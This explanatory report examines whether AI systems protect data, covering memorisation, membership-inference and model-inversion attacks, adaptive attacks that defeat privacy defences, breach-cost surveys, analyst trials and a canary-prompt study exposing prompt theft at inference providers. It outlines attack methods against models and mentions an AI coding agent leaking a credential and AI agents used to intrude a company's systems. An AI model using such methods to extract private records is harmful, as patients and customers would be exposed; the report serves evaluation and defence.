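# Can AI keep data safe from breaches? Claimed and demonstrated security of AI systems

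## What a security claim says and what would prove it

AI data security means protecting the personal and confidential data that AI systems learn from, receive from users and look up while they work. These systems can leak data in ways that an ordinary database cannot. A thief can copy a hospital's files whether or not the hospital uses AI, but a language model trained on those files may also reproduce passages from them in its answers, and someone who questions it repeatedly may be able to infer whether a particular person's file was among them. A breach here means any event in which data reaches someone not entitled to it, whether by theft, by accident or by inference from a model's behaviour.

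Suppliers make two claims about AI and breaches, often without distinguishing them. One is that AI helps to defend data, for instance by spotting an intruder on a network sooner than a person would. The other is that an AI system does not itself leak the data it holds. Evidence for one claim does not support the other, since a hospital could have an excellent AI intrusion detector and also a chatbot that discloses patient letters. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence as separate areas of work in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (December 2025), with a third area for thwarting attackers who use AI.

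### Where the data sits

A hospital might build a chatbot for its staff by taking a language model that a company has already trained and training it further on 100,000 patient letters, so that it picks up the hospital's vocabulary and habits. The hospital then connects the model to its current patient records, so that a doctor can ask which drugs a patient is taking and get an up-to-date answer.

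*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report commissioned under an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, describes how data moves through systems of this kind. Training begins with a large collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, a program measures how far off the prediction was, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After thousands or millions of rounds, these numbers, called weights, contain everything the model has learned. Some training text can survive in the weights almost word for word, even though documents are not stored there as files. Researchers call it memorisation when a model encodes a specific example beyond what general patterns would let it predict. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, specialised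 collection, in this case the letters.

A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It contains the doctor's question and usually much more, because the software around the model adds standing instructions and any documents it has found. Answering does not change the model's weights, so the prompt leaves no trace in the model. But the supplier may keep the prompt in its logs, and if it later trains a new model on those logs, the prompt may leave a trace in that model.

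The chatbot finds current records using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The hospital computes an embedding for each passage in its records and stores them all in an index. When a doctor asks a question, software computes the question's embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and pastes them into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its security advantage over fine-tuning is that the hospital can delete a record from the index at any time and can check before every search whether the doctor may see that patient's records. Once a model has been fine-tuned on a letter, the hospital can't delete the letter or restrict access to it in these ways.

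Some chatbots also act. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents (models that carry out tasks through other software), adds databases, outside services and a memory of past sessions to the places that such a system touches. At the hospital, the inventory looks like this:

| Place | What it holds | One way out |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The 100,000 letters | Someone copies the files |
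| Weights | Whatever the model memorised from the letters | A user's questions draw out a passage |
| Prompts and logs | Staff questions, pasted notes, answers | An intruder or a supplier's employee reads the logs |
| Document index | Current records and their embeddings | A search returns a record to someone who may not see it |
| Connected tools | Mail, calendar, booking system | The chatbot sends a record to an outside address |

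*Position* (2025), which reviews 1,322 privacy papers from the past decade, argues that memorised training text has received disproportionate attention, while the more pressing harms come from data collection, leaks during use and the actions of agents.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that memorisation does happen, though, in a project at Yale similar to the hospital's. The team fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records to suggest diagnoses, and one model's first suggestion was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. In 10,000 outputs, the same model also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The team had deliberately left identifiers in the records to measure how many would be reproduced, so a hospital that removes them first should expect fewer. It should still expect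 some, because automatic detection can miss identifiers. When people read 200 outputs that overlapped with the source notes, they found 30 identifiers that the detection tool had missed.

### The parts of a claim

A supplier who tells the hospital "your data is secure" may mean only that its system encrypts data on disk and as it crosses the network. Encryption protects the data from someone who steals a disk or taps a line, but it doesn't stop a nurse's question from bringing up a neighbour's record, because the system decrypts the record before it answers.

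The sentence does not specify which data it covers, and a supplier might protect the letters well and the logs badly. It also lacks a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what they want. A stranger with no login, a curious member of staff and an engineer who holds a copy of the weights have very different chances of success, and a defence that stops the stranger may not hinder the engineer at all.

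The evidence for a security claim also depends on which kind of leakage was measured and what baseline it was compared with. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on AI lists four kinds of privacy attack: reconstructing data, inferring whether a record was in the training set, inferring some property of the training set as a whole, and copying the model. A system that resists one may not resist the others. Li and colleagues measured how often a model reproduced a run of 30 tokens from a patient's record. With 500 tokens of input, their fine-tuned version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, did so 28.17% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 7.24% even though it had never trained on those records, presumably because clinical notes contain many stock phrases. Only the difference between the two rates can therefore be attributed to fine-tuning.

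In the same experiment, the fine-tuned model's figure fell from 28.17% to 2.29% when the input was cut from 500 tokens to 50. A supplier could truthfully publish either number, so a claim has to include the model version, what the attacker already holds, how many questions they may ask and which features were switched on.

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, and it has the most settled measure. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 letters that the hospital used for training and 1,000 that it held back, and tries two attacks.

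- Attack A flags 40 of the training letters and 1 of the others. Its true-positive rate, the share of real members it flags, is 4%. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags by mistake, is 0.1%.
- Attack B flags 600 of the training letters and 500 of the others, for rates of 60% and 50%.

A is right about 40 of the 41 patients it flags, so an attacker can be nearly certain about each of them, while a flag from B is little better than a coin toss. B still looks more dangerous when the two are scored by overall accuracy, because 55% of its verdicts are right, against 52% for A. Careful evaluators therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

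Even that figure can understate the risk to the people most exposed. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed this in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They compared 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the pictures, so they could compute the rates for each picture. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack caught 4% of members on average, but it caught the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The exposed pictures tended to be unusual, such as a boat on land, or mislabeled. In a hospital's data, they would probably be the records of patients with rare diagnoses.

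Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one chosen person was in the training set and nothing else. Among 100,000 letters, an attack on it would have a true-positive rate of 0.001%, so the defence would pass any test that averages over patients. Their results come from one set of images and may not hold for letters, but the problem with averaging does not depend on the data.

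A supplier could combine these pieces into a claim that the hospital can check, such as: "Suppose a staff member has an ordinary login, knows how we trained this version of the model, and can ask it up to 10,000 questions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they can detect that a patient's letter was in the training set at most 1% of the time, even for the most exposed patient we could find." This claim covers only the letters, so the current records need a separate one.

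### What counts as evidence

The weakest support for a claim is a promise or a written policy. It records what the supplier intends, and if it is in a contract the hospital can sue when the supplier breaks it, but it is not an observation of the system. Sometimes there is little other evidence. Barberá points out that users of a closed model depend entirely on the provider's safeguards and can hardly verify them. Questioning a chatbot, for example, will not reveal whether the company deleted last month's logs.

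A certificate of process is better evidence, because an outsider has checked. The usual one is a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor evaluates an organisation's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. It can show that a company has rules about who may open the logs and that it followed them during the audit period. It does not show whether the model recites letters, since an auditor can approve every access rule without testing for that. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says customers should ask which services such a report covers, how old the testing is, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. The article was prompted by a whistleblower who alleged that Delve, a compliance start-up, had produced fraudulent audit reports for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of the account.

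The next kind of evidence comes from attacking the system. Most tests use fixed attacks, a standard set that the tester runs unchanged against every defence. If a fixed attack succeeds, the system leaks. If it fails, the defence may be sound, or it may only have blocked that particular attack. HAMP, one of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues examined, is an example of the second case. Standard membership attacks use a model's confidence to infer whether it trained on an example, because models tend to be surer about examples they trained on. HAMP replaces the confidence scores with random ones that keep only the ranking of the answers, and against it the standard attack reached a true-positive rate of 2.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues then ignored the scores. They showed the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each picture and noted only whether it named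 each one correctly, which it did more reliably for pictures it had trained on. Measured leakage almost tripled, which showed that HAMP had hidden the information from the standard attack without removing it.

They used an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the threat model. The gap between fixed and adaptive results can be very large. Aerni and colleagues adapted their attacks where needed and aimed them at planted test records that stood in for the most exposed ones. They measured between 2 and more than 50 times as much leakage as the usual evaluation, and the ranking of the five defences changed. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same pattern for model inversion, the reconstruction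 of private inputs or training records from a model's outputs or weights. Retuning the attack to each defence raised measured leakage by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls testing against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", and developers have come to a similar view. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of protecting its own model, treats fixed attacks as a baseline and then moves on to adaptive ones.

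How much an adaptive test proves depends on who adapts it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Those defences guarded against inputs altered to make a model err, not against leaks, but testing defences against leaks involves the same difficulty. A hospital reading a test report should therefore ask who attacked the defence, for how long, and whether they had any reason to want it to hold.

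Even with better attackers, such tests cannot prove that a system is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that one can see a system fail but can never see that it is secure, since it may have flaws that no one has found yet. Herley gives a personal example of a six-letter lowercase password that had protected an account at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. Tests can also miss a flaw by chance. If one question in every 1,000 drew out a patient's name, a tester who asked 1,000 questions at random would still have a 37% chance of seeing no names, and a real attacker does not choose questions at random.

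A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence because it can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no test can do, but it does so only if its assumptions hold. *SoK* (2024), a study of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core. Researchers had proved that information in seL4 flows only where the security policy permits. Spectre, a processor flaw that emerged five years later, let information out by a route the proof did not cover.

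SELENA, another defence that Aerni and colleagues attacked, failed in a similar way. It trains several teacher models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each record, only the teachers that were not trained on that record. Its designers proved that the teachers' answers about a record, taken alone, reveal nothing about whether it was in the training set. But a teacher that was not trained on a record may have been trained on a near-copy. For mislabelled pictures, the attack's true-positive rate rose from 13.8% to 52.7% when the data could also contain a duplicate. Near-copies are common among hospital letters, because each follow-up letter repeats much of the one before, though SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice.

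The ranking therefore applies only to evidence about the same claim. A proof about the wrong data is less useful to the hospital than a competent attack on the right data. The leading proof for trained models is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. It could cover the 100,000 letters, but it doesn't protect the current records, which the chatbot reads afresh each time a doctor asks a question.

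## Does using AI for defence reduce breaches?

Suppliers of defensive AI sell tools for spotting unusual network activity, sorting the resulting alarms, and finding software flaws before attackers do.

To spot unusual activity, a program first records what is normal. If a billing clerk at a hospital usually opens about 40 patient files a day, the program raises an alarm when the clerk's account opens 4,000 in one night. But intrusions are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the program rarely misjudges an event. Suppose the hospital's network logs a million events a day, an intruder causes 10 of them, and the program has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even if it catches all 10, it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

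In larger organisations, analysts in a security operations centre look up the computer, account or file behind each alarm and decide whether to act. They often can't keep up. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. A language model can collect the evidence, draft a verdict and move the most worrying cases to the top of the queue.

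Fuzzing is a common way to find flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can read the program's code, suggest where to look, and then write a patch to repair the flaw.

A tool can do any of these jobs well without preventing a breach. A quick verdict helps only if it is right and someone acts on it, and a patch helps only once the hospital installs it.

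### IBM's survey of breached organisations

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) estimates that extensive use of AI and automation in security saves $1.93 million per breach, compared with using none. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Their average breach cost $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the survey, the 36% of organisations that used these tools extensively paid an average of $4 million per breach and took 215 days to identify and contain it. Those that used none paid $5.93 million and took 280 days.

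These figures can't show that AI prevented any breaches, because every organisation in the sample had one. Suppose 1,000 hospitals buy a tool and 1,000 similar hospitals don't. If 20 of the buyers and 50 of the others suffer a breach, the tool has probably prevented some, but if 50 in each group do, it has probably prevented none. A comparison of costs among only the breached hospitals could give the same result in both cases. It could even make a good tool look bad, because if the tool stopped all the small breaches and missed the large ones, the breached hospitals that used it would have a higher average cost.

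IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that extensive users of security AI paid $1.9 million less per breach than non-users, but this doesn't show that AI caused the saving. Organisations that can afford extensive security AI probably also have more staff and better procedures, which could account for the difference. In the same report, organisations with little or no shortage of security staff paid $1.57 million less than those with a severe shortage, and organisations that built security checks into their software development paid $1.13 million less than those that did little or none of this. Many of the same organisations presumably appear in all three comparisons, so nobody can add up the savings or credit them to one cause.

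The trend over time doesn't show that AI defences help either. The average cost of a breach fell from $4.88 million to $4.44 million in 2025, which Kessem (2025), writing for IBM in *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, credited to AI-powered defences. In the 2026 survey, the share of extensive users of AI rose from 32% to 36%, yet the average cost reached a record high. Extensive users also took 11 days longer to identify and contain a breach than in the 2025 survey, while non-users took four days less. Ponemon draws a different sample each year, so all these changes, including the fall that IBM credited to AI, may mean very little.

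IBM, which sells security AI, warns in its 2025 account of the survey's method that the sample is not statistical, so margins of error do not apply, and that the researchers extrapolated costs from interviews. They left out very small and very large breaches. They also counted any event that potentially put records at risk, whether or not data reached the wrong person.

### The $6 million figure

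The 2026 survey produced two averages that round to $6 million, and they measure different things.

| Kind of breach | Average cost |
|---|---|
| All breaches in the survey | $4.99 million |
| Malicious attack without AI | $5.03 million |
| Malicious attack in which the attacker used AI | $6.04 million |
| Model inversion attack on the victim's own AI | $6.07 million |

IBM's press release (2026) gives an average cost of $6 million for breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malicious software. IBM's page for the report gives the same average for breaches involving model inversion. Both are correct, since ComplexDiscovery lists the two averages separately. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) wrongly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches.

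The inversion figure is hard to interpret, though. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines model inversion as using a model's outputs to infer or reconstruct sensitive training data. This definition would include a chatbot repeating a letter it memorised in training. The 2025 report used the same category but did not define it in its chapter on AI or its account of the method.

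The average is also probably based on few cases. In 2025, 13% of the 600 organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 24% of those, or about 19 organisations, named inversion. In 2026, the share reporting such a breach rose to 21%, or about 126 organisations. If 24% of them again named inversion, the $6.07 million is an average of about 30 estimates, and one or two very expensive breaches could have changed it substantially. The 2025 survey also let respondents name several types of incident, so some of the cost of an "inversion" breach may have come from something else.

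It is also unclear how the victims knew they had suffered an inversion attack. Such an attack can consist entirely of questions to a model, which may look much like anyone else's questions in the logs. A sudden flood of similar questions would be suspicious, but it would not reveal what the attacker had reconstructed. To be sure, the victim would have to obtain the reconstructed data, match it to the training set and rule out the possibility that someone had copied the files. Ponemon relied on what people said about their own organisations. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach in 2026, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI, so many would have struggled to tell who had been questioning the model. Some of the reported inversion attacks may have been ordinary thefts of training data.

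### Experiments with security analysts

To test directly whether a tool prevents breaches, researchers would give it to a random half of a large group of hospitals and count the breaches in each half. If 5% of hospitals without the tool suffered a breach each year and the tool halved that rate, a one-year trial would need about 900 hospitals in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. How analysts handle alerts is much easier to measure, because alerts arrive every day.

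In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent for Microsoft, which sells it. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Bono had 167 outside analysts each classify 25 emails as malicious or harmless. He randomly assigned 52 analysts to work without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue, and 59 got the reordered queue without being told about the agent. Bono calculated that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

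That calculation assumes that analysts never open emails the agent classifies as harmless, which is how Microsoft's product works. Analysts in the experiment did open them, and Bono later calculated what would have happened if they had not. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the experiment, but on Microsoft's larger samples about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, and it catches about 80% of the malicious emails. At that accuracy, the gain falls to a factor of 5, or 3.1 if 20% of reported emails are malicious instead of 12%.

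For the hospital, the number of attacks that get through matters more than the number of emails sorted per minute. Analysts working alone caught 79% of the malicious emails. They caught 88% with a flawless agent, but only 70% with one that missed a fifth of them, because nobody looked at the emails it wrongly cleared. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimated the drop with the flawed agent at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the extra speed does not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to establish that. The published numbers imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points, so the true loss could be as large as about 15 points.

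Bono also deliberately labelled some malicious emails as harmless and attached a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false label missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close "harmless" cases by itself, since people tend to agree with it anyway. It is also a reason to be wary of suppliers who offer human review as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

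Evidence from live operations is weaker. Bono and colleagues compared 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts, with 88 similar organisations that had not, over 95,522 incidents. They measured how long incidents took to be marked as resolved after an analyst opened them. In the third month, the adopters had become 30% faster relative to the others, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. There was no significant difference in the first two months. They warn that they cannot attribute the change to Copilot, because an organisation might have bought it after a budget increase that also paid for more analysts. They also could not tell from this measure whether analysts had resolved an incident correctly or closed it too soon.

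*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines what analysts do with an AI's judgement. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university's security centre and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Six other analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The AI called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of network tunnel that the analysts knew students often set up, but the AI had no way to look this up. In the seven cases of outright disagreement, the AI said "malicious" and the analyst said "harmless".

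Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, compared with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether the centre caught more intruders. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) also measures time, and reports a far larger gain for its authors' own system, from about four hours per ticket to 10 minutes.

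### Finding flaws automatically

Flaw-finding is easier to test, because organisers can plant flaws and count how many a system finds. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that experts hid realistic flaws in real open-source software, and each team's system had to find and patch them without human help once it was running. The organisers checked the patches by hand after the competition.

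In the AIxCC final, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these as 77% and 61% of 70 flaws, with patches taking an average of 45 minutes and each successful task costing about $152. A separate DARPA account gives 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63 flaws, compared with 37% and 25% at the semifinal in August 2024. The improvement is large either way, but these figures combine the results of all the finalists, so an organisation that ran only one of the systems should expect to find fewer flaws.

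The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, by the US health research agency ARPA-H. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C programs. The systems produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. A second paper titled *SoK*, a 2026 analysis of this competition, finds a persistent gap between what the techniques can do and how reliably the complete systems work.

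Development has continued since the final. According to a daily.dev summary of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation, the competition uncovered 27 confirmed real flaws, and one tool, FuzzingBrain, found 62 more across 26 projects.

This is good evidence that AI can find and repair flaws cheaply. Whether it reduces breaches depends on how quickly the hospital installs the repairs, since attackers can use similar tools to search for flaws in software it has not updated. Few organisations seem to use AI for this. In IBM's 2026 survey, half had AI agents for hunting and containing threats, but only 18% used them to find and manage flaws.

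### Attackers with AI

In that survey, a quarter of the organisations that had suffered a malicious attack said the attacker used AI, and another 11% couldn't tell. IBM calls the first figure a 56% increase on the year before. The comparison is shaky because the 2025 report's figure, 16%, was a share of all breaches, including those that began with human error or a technical failure.

According to ComplexDiscovery, deepfakes and other impersonation made up 45% of the AI-driven attacks, AI-enabled malware 19% and AI-generated phishing 17%. These figures come from victims' accounts, and a victim may not know whether a person or a model wrote a convincing email. IBM reports that 62% of the AI-driven attacks targeted critical infrastructure, with financial services and energy companies hit most, though that share also depends on which industries Ponemon sampled.

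None of this shows that a hospital needs AI to defend itself. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the survey (2026), phishing was the most common way for attackers to get in for the fourth year running. The hospital can guard against stolen passwords without AI by switching to passkeys, a login method designed to resist phishing, which IBM recommended in its 2025 report. Many organisations lack more basic safeguards. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 53% of the breached organisations had not encrypted their sensitive data, and another 10% did not know whether they had.

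## Tracing where prompts go and who can read them

When a doctor asks the hospital's chatbot which drugs a patient is taking, the question and the patient's record may pass through several companies' computers. Encryption normally protects them as they travel between companies, but each company has to decrypt the prompt to forward or answer it.

Suppose the hospital rents a model instead of running one itself. Its application sends the prompt, including the patient's record, to a router such as OpenRouter, a company that offers many models through one connection. The router picks a supplier for the requested model. This may be a hosting provider, which runs the model on its own servers, or a reseller, which passes the prompt on again. The answer returns the same way.

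| Stop | What is readable there | Where a copy may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's application | Question, record and answer | Chat history, error reports |
| Router | The whole prompt and answer | Request logs |
| Reseller | The whole prompt and answer | Request logs, if the seller turns them on |
| Hosting provider | The whole prompt and answer | Logs, security monitoring, text cached in memory |
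| Model | The whole prompt and answer | Its weights, if someone later trains it on the logs |

The hospital may have a contract only with the router and not know who receives its prompts after that. Some companies in this trade are disreputable. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that sold access to Anthropic's models for 5–15% of the official price, and cites a warning from the security company Okta that the operator of such a service sees every prompt and could leak or sell it. Some operators do sell prompts, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, because real requests make good training data. Coinlive reports on a study of 428 routers, most of them free and from public communities, in which 17 (4%) accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted. The sample was weighted towards less reputable routers.

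### What zero data retention promises

Reputable suppliers often offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store requests or responses, but they define it differently. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenRouter promises no "routine" storage, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. It also doesn't count as storage any text that a provider holds in working memory to avoid processing the same passage twice.

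The promise not to keep customers' data makes it harder to catch people who misuse a model over many conversations. Anthropic therefore began requiring business customers who used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, though it has since softened the rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which software looks for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. The data stays on the customer's servers, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls.

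A hospital can also pick the wrong setting. Opting out of training in its OpenRouter account excludes suppliers that train on prompts but not those that store them, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out. The hospital would have to switch on zero data retention (ZDR) separately, and even that only selects suppliers whose stated policy is not to store prompts. Another gateway, Tangle, excludes independent operators from its ZDR routes, according to its documentation, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. These operators report for themselves which provider they use, and Tangle can't check.

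### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested such promises from the outside in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, unique fake secrets that reveal a leak if someone later uses them. Some were web links, and others were keys to accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

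KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys worked but opened only empty accounts that logged every action. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Dragos sent each secret in only one request, to one provider. If anyone used a secret, Dragos therefore knew which prompt had leaked and through which model, router and privacy setting.

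The team also mapped the routes. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. Other requests contained small errors. When a provider rejected one of these, each company on the way back wrapped the error message in its own, and the layers showed which companies had handled the request. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

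The most serious finding was that intruders were stealing data from at least three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest theft, the thief took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, when every request was stolen. In some cases the thief tried the keys within hours, then looked through storage, searched for more passwords, tried to switch on AI models in the accounts and tried to add new users to keep access. The stolen keys were used to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems.

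Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that the intruder was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems, and KBY Technologies notes that a retention setting could not have protected them there. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR. The providers may still have kept their promise, because a company can delete every prompt as soon as it has answered and still lose them all to someone who copies them on arrival.

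Sellers on an open marketplace for AI models read prompts without breaking in. They offered the lowest price, turned on request logging and collected what came through. Dragos found them by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and seeing which secrets someone then used. One person on a home connection in France took the passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to Dragos's test servers. A router had also been forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without disclosing it, but its operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

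The third finding comes closest to a broken promise. Between July and October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. They fetched about two-thirds of the links in requests marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". Prompts sent to American hosting providers that resold the lab's models triggered the same fetching.

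A fetch shows that software read the link, not that anyone stored it. A security scanner might open each link as it arrives to check for malicious pages. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that large American providers also fetched links after a request. One case gives stronger evidence of storage. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace application, and within two minutes three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so somebody must have had a stored copy. KBY Technologies infers that the whole prompt was stored, but a log of links alone would have been enough.

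### How the companies replied

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider), some only as a precaution. It told customers who might have been affected and is adapting Dragos's method to repeat the checks. Before the checks, customers who selected ZDR were relying on providers' stated policies, at least some of which did not match what the providers' systems did.

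OpenRouter links to notices from three providers, and ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises them:

- Together AI had stored samples of prompts from June and July. An AI coding agent exposed a credential for one of the company's code repositories, which let an outsider download the samples.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
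- Novita set up its routing wrongly and sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes them, from 28 May to 11 November.

Deleting prompts quickly would have prevented only the first of these. Phala's attacker was on a working server, and Novita sent the prompts to another company by mistake. ENTER.CO says that these are the three providers OpenRouter removed, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named those three. It is also unclear whether they are the three where Dragos found intruders.

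MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some automatically. It said the affected requests included ZDR ones, whose senders had asked for nothing to be kept. In the hospital's case, such a link might open a patient's scan. MiniMax has deleted the links and stopped extracting them on the routes it has confirmed, and it says it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties. Dragos hasn't said whether MiniMax is the lab it observed.

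Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of those models on its platform to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed and to revoke it. This works for passwords, but not for sensitive information that can't be revoked, such as a patient's diagnosis.

Dragos sells security products, and outsiders can't check most of its account because it withholds the providers' names. The study also doesn't establish how often prompts leak in general. A couple of hundred stolen keys are about 0.01% of two million prompts, but that average doesn't describe any actual customer, because the provider lost everything during certain periods and perhaps nothing at other times. *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* notes that the results don't show that all AI providers expose conversations. The results may also understate the problem, because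 Dragos could detect only readers who used what they found.

### Data that suppliers keep elsewhere

Prompts can also leak from places users never see. In November 2026, a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, exposed chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking application. Many of the people who typed those chats had probably never heard of Fireworks. 302.ai, a platform that gives access to many AI models, had 17.6 million files in open storage.

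Some chatbot conversations are published deliberately. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets* found a working AWS key, tied to a Brazilian lending company, in a public collection of such conversations. Someone had pasted the key into a chatbot along with some code. About 18 copies of the collection were in circulation, and deleting the original conversation would not have removed them.

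A retention promise also usually doesn't cover the records a supplier keeps about its customers. According to eSecurity Planet (October 2026), the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights. It said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. If Anthropic's account is right, it kept its promises about conversations, but some customers' details were still exposed.

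### How to run a canary test

A hospital can repeat Dragos's experiment on a small scale. It creates a few thousand AWS keys for empty accounts and puts each one into a different, realistic prompt about an invented patient. It sends each prompt once and records the time, model, router, provider and privacy settings. It also creates a few hundred keys that it never sends, then watches all the accounts. If someone uses an unsent key, the leak is in the hospital's own systems.

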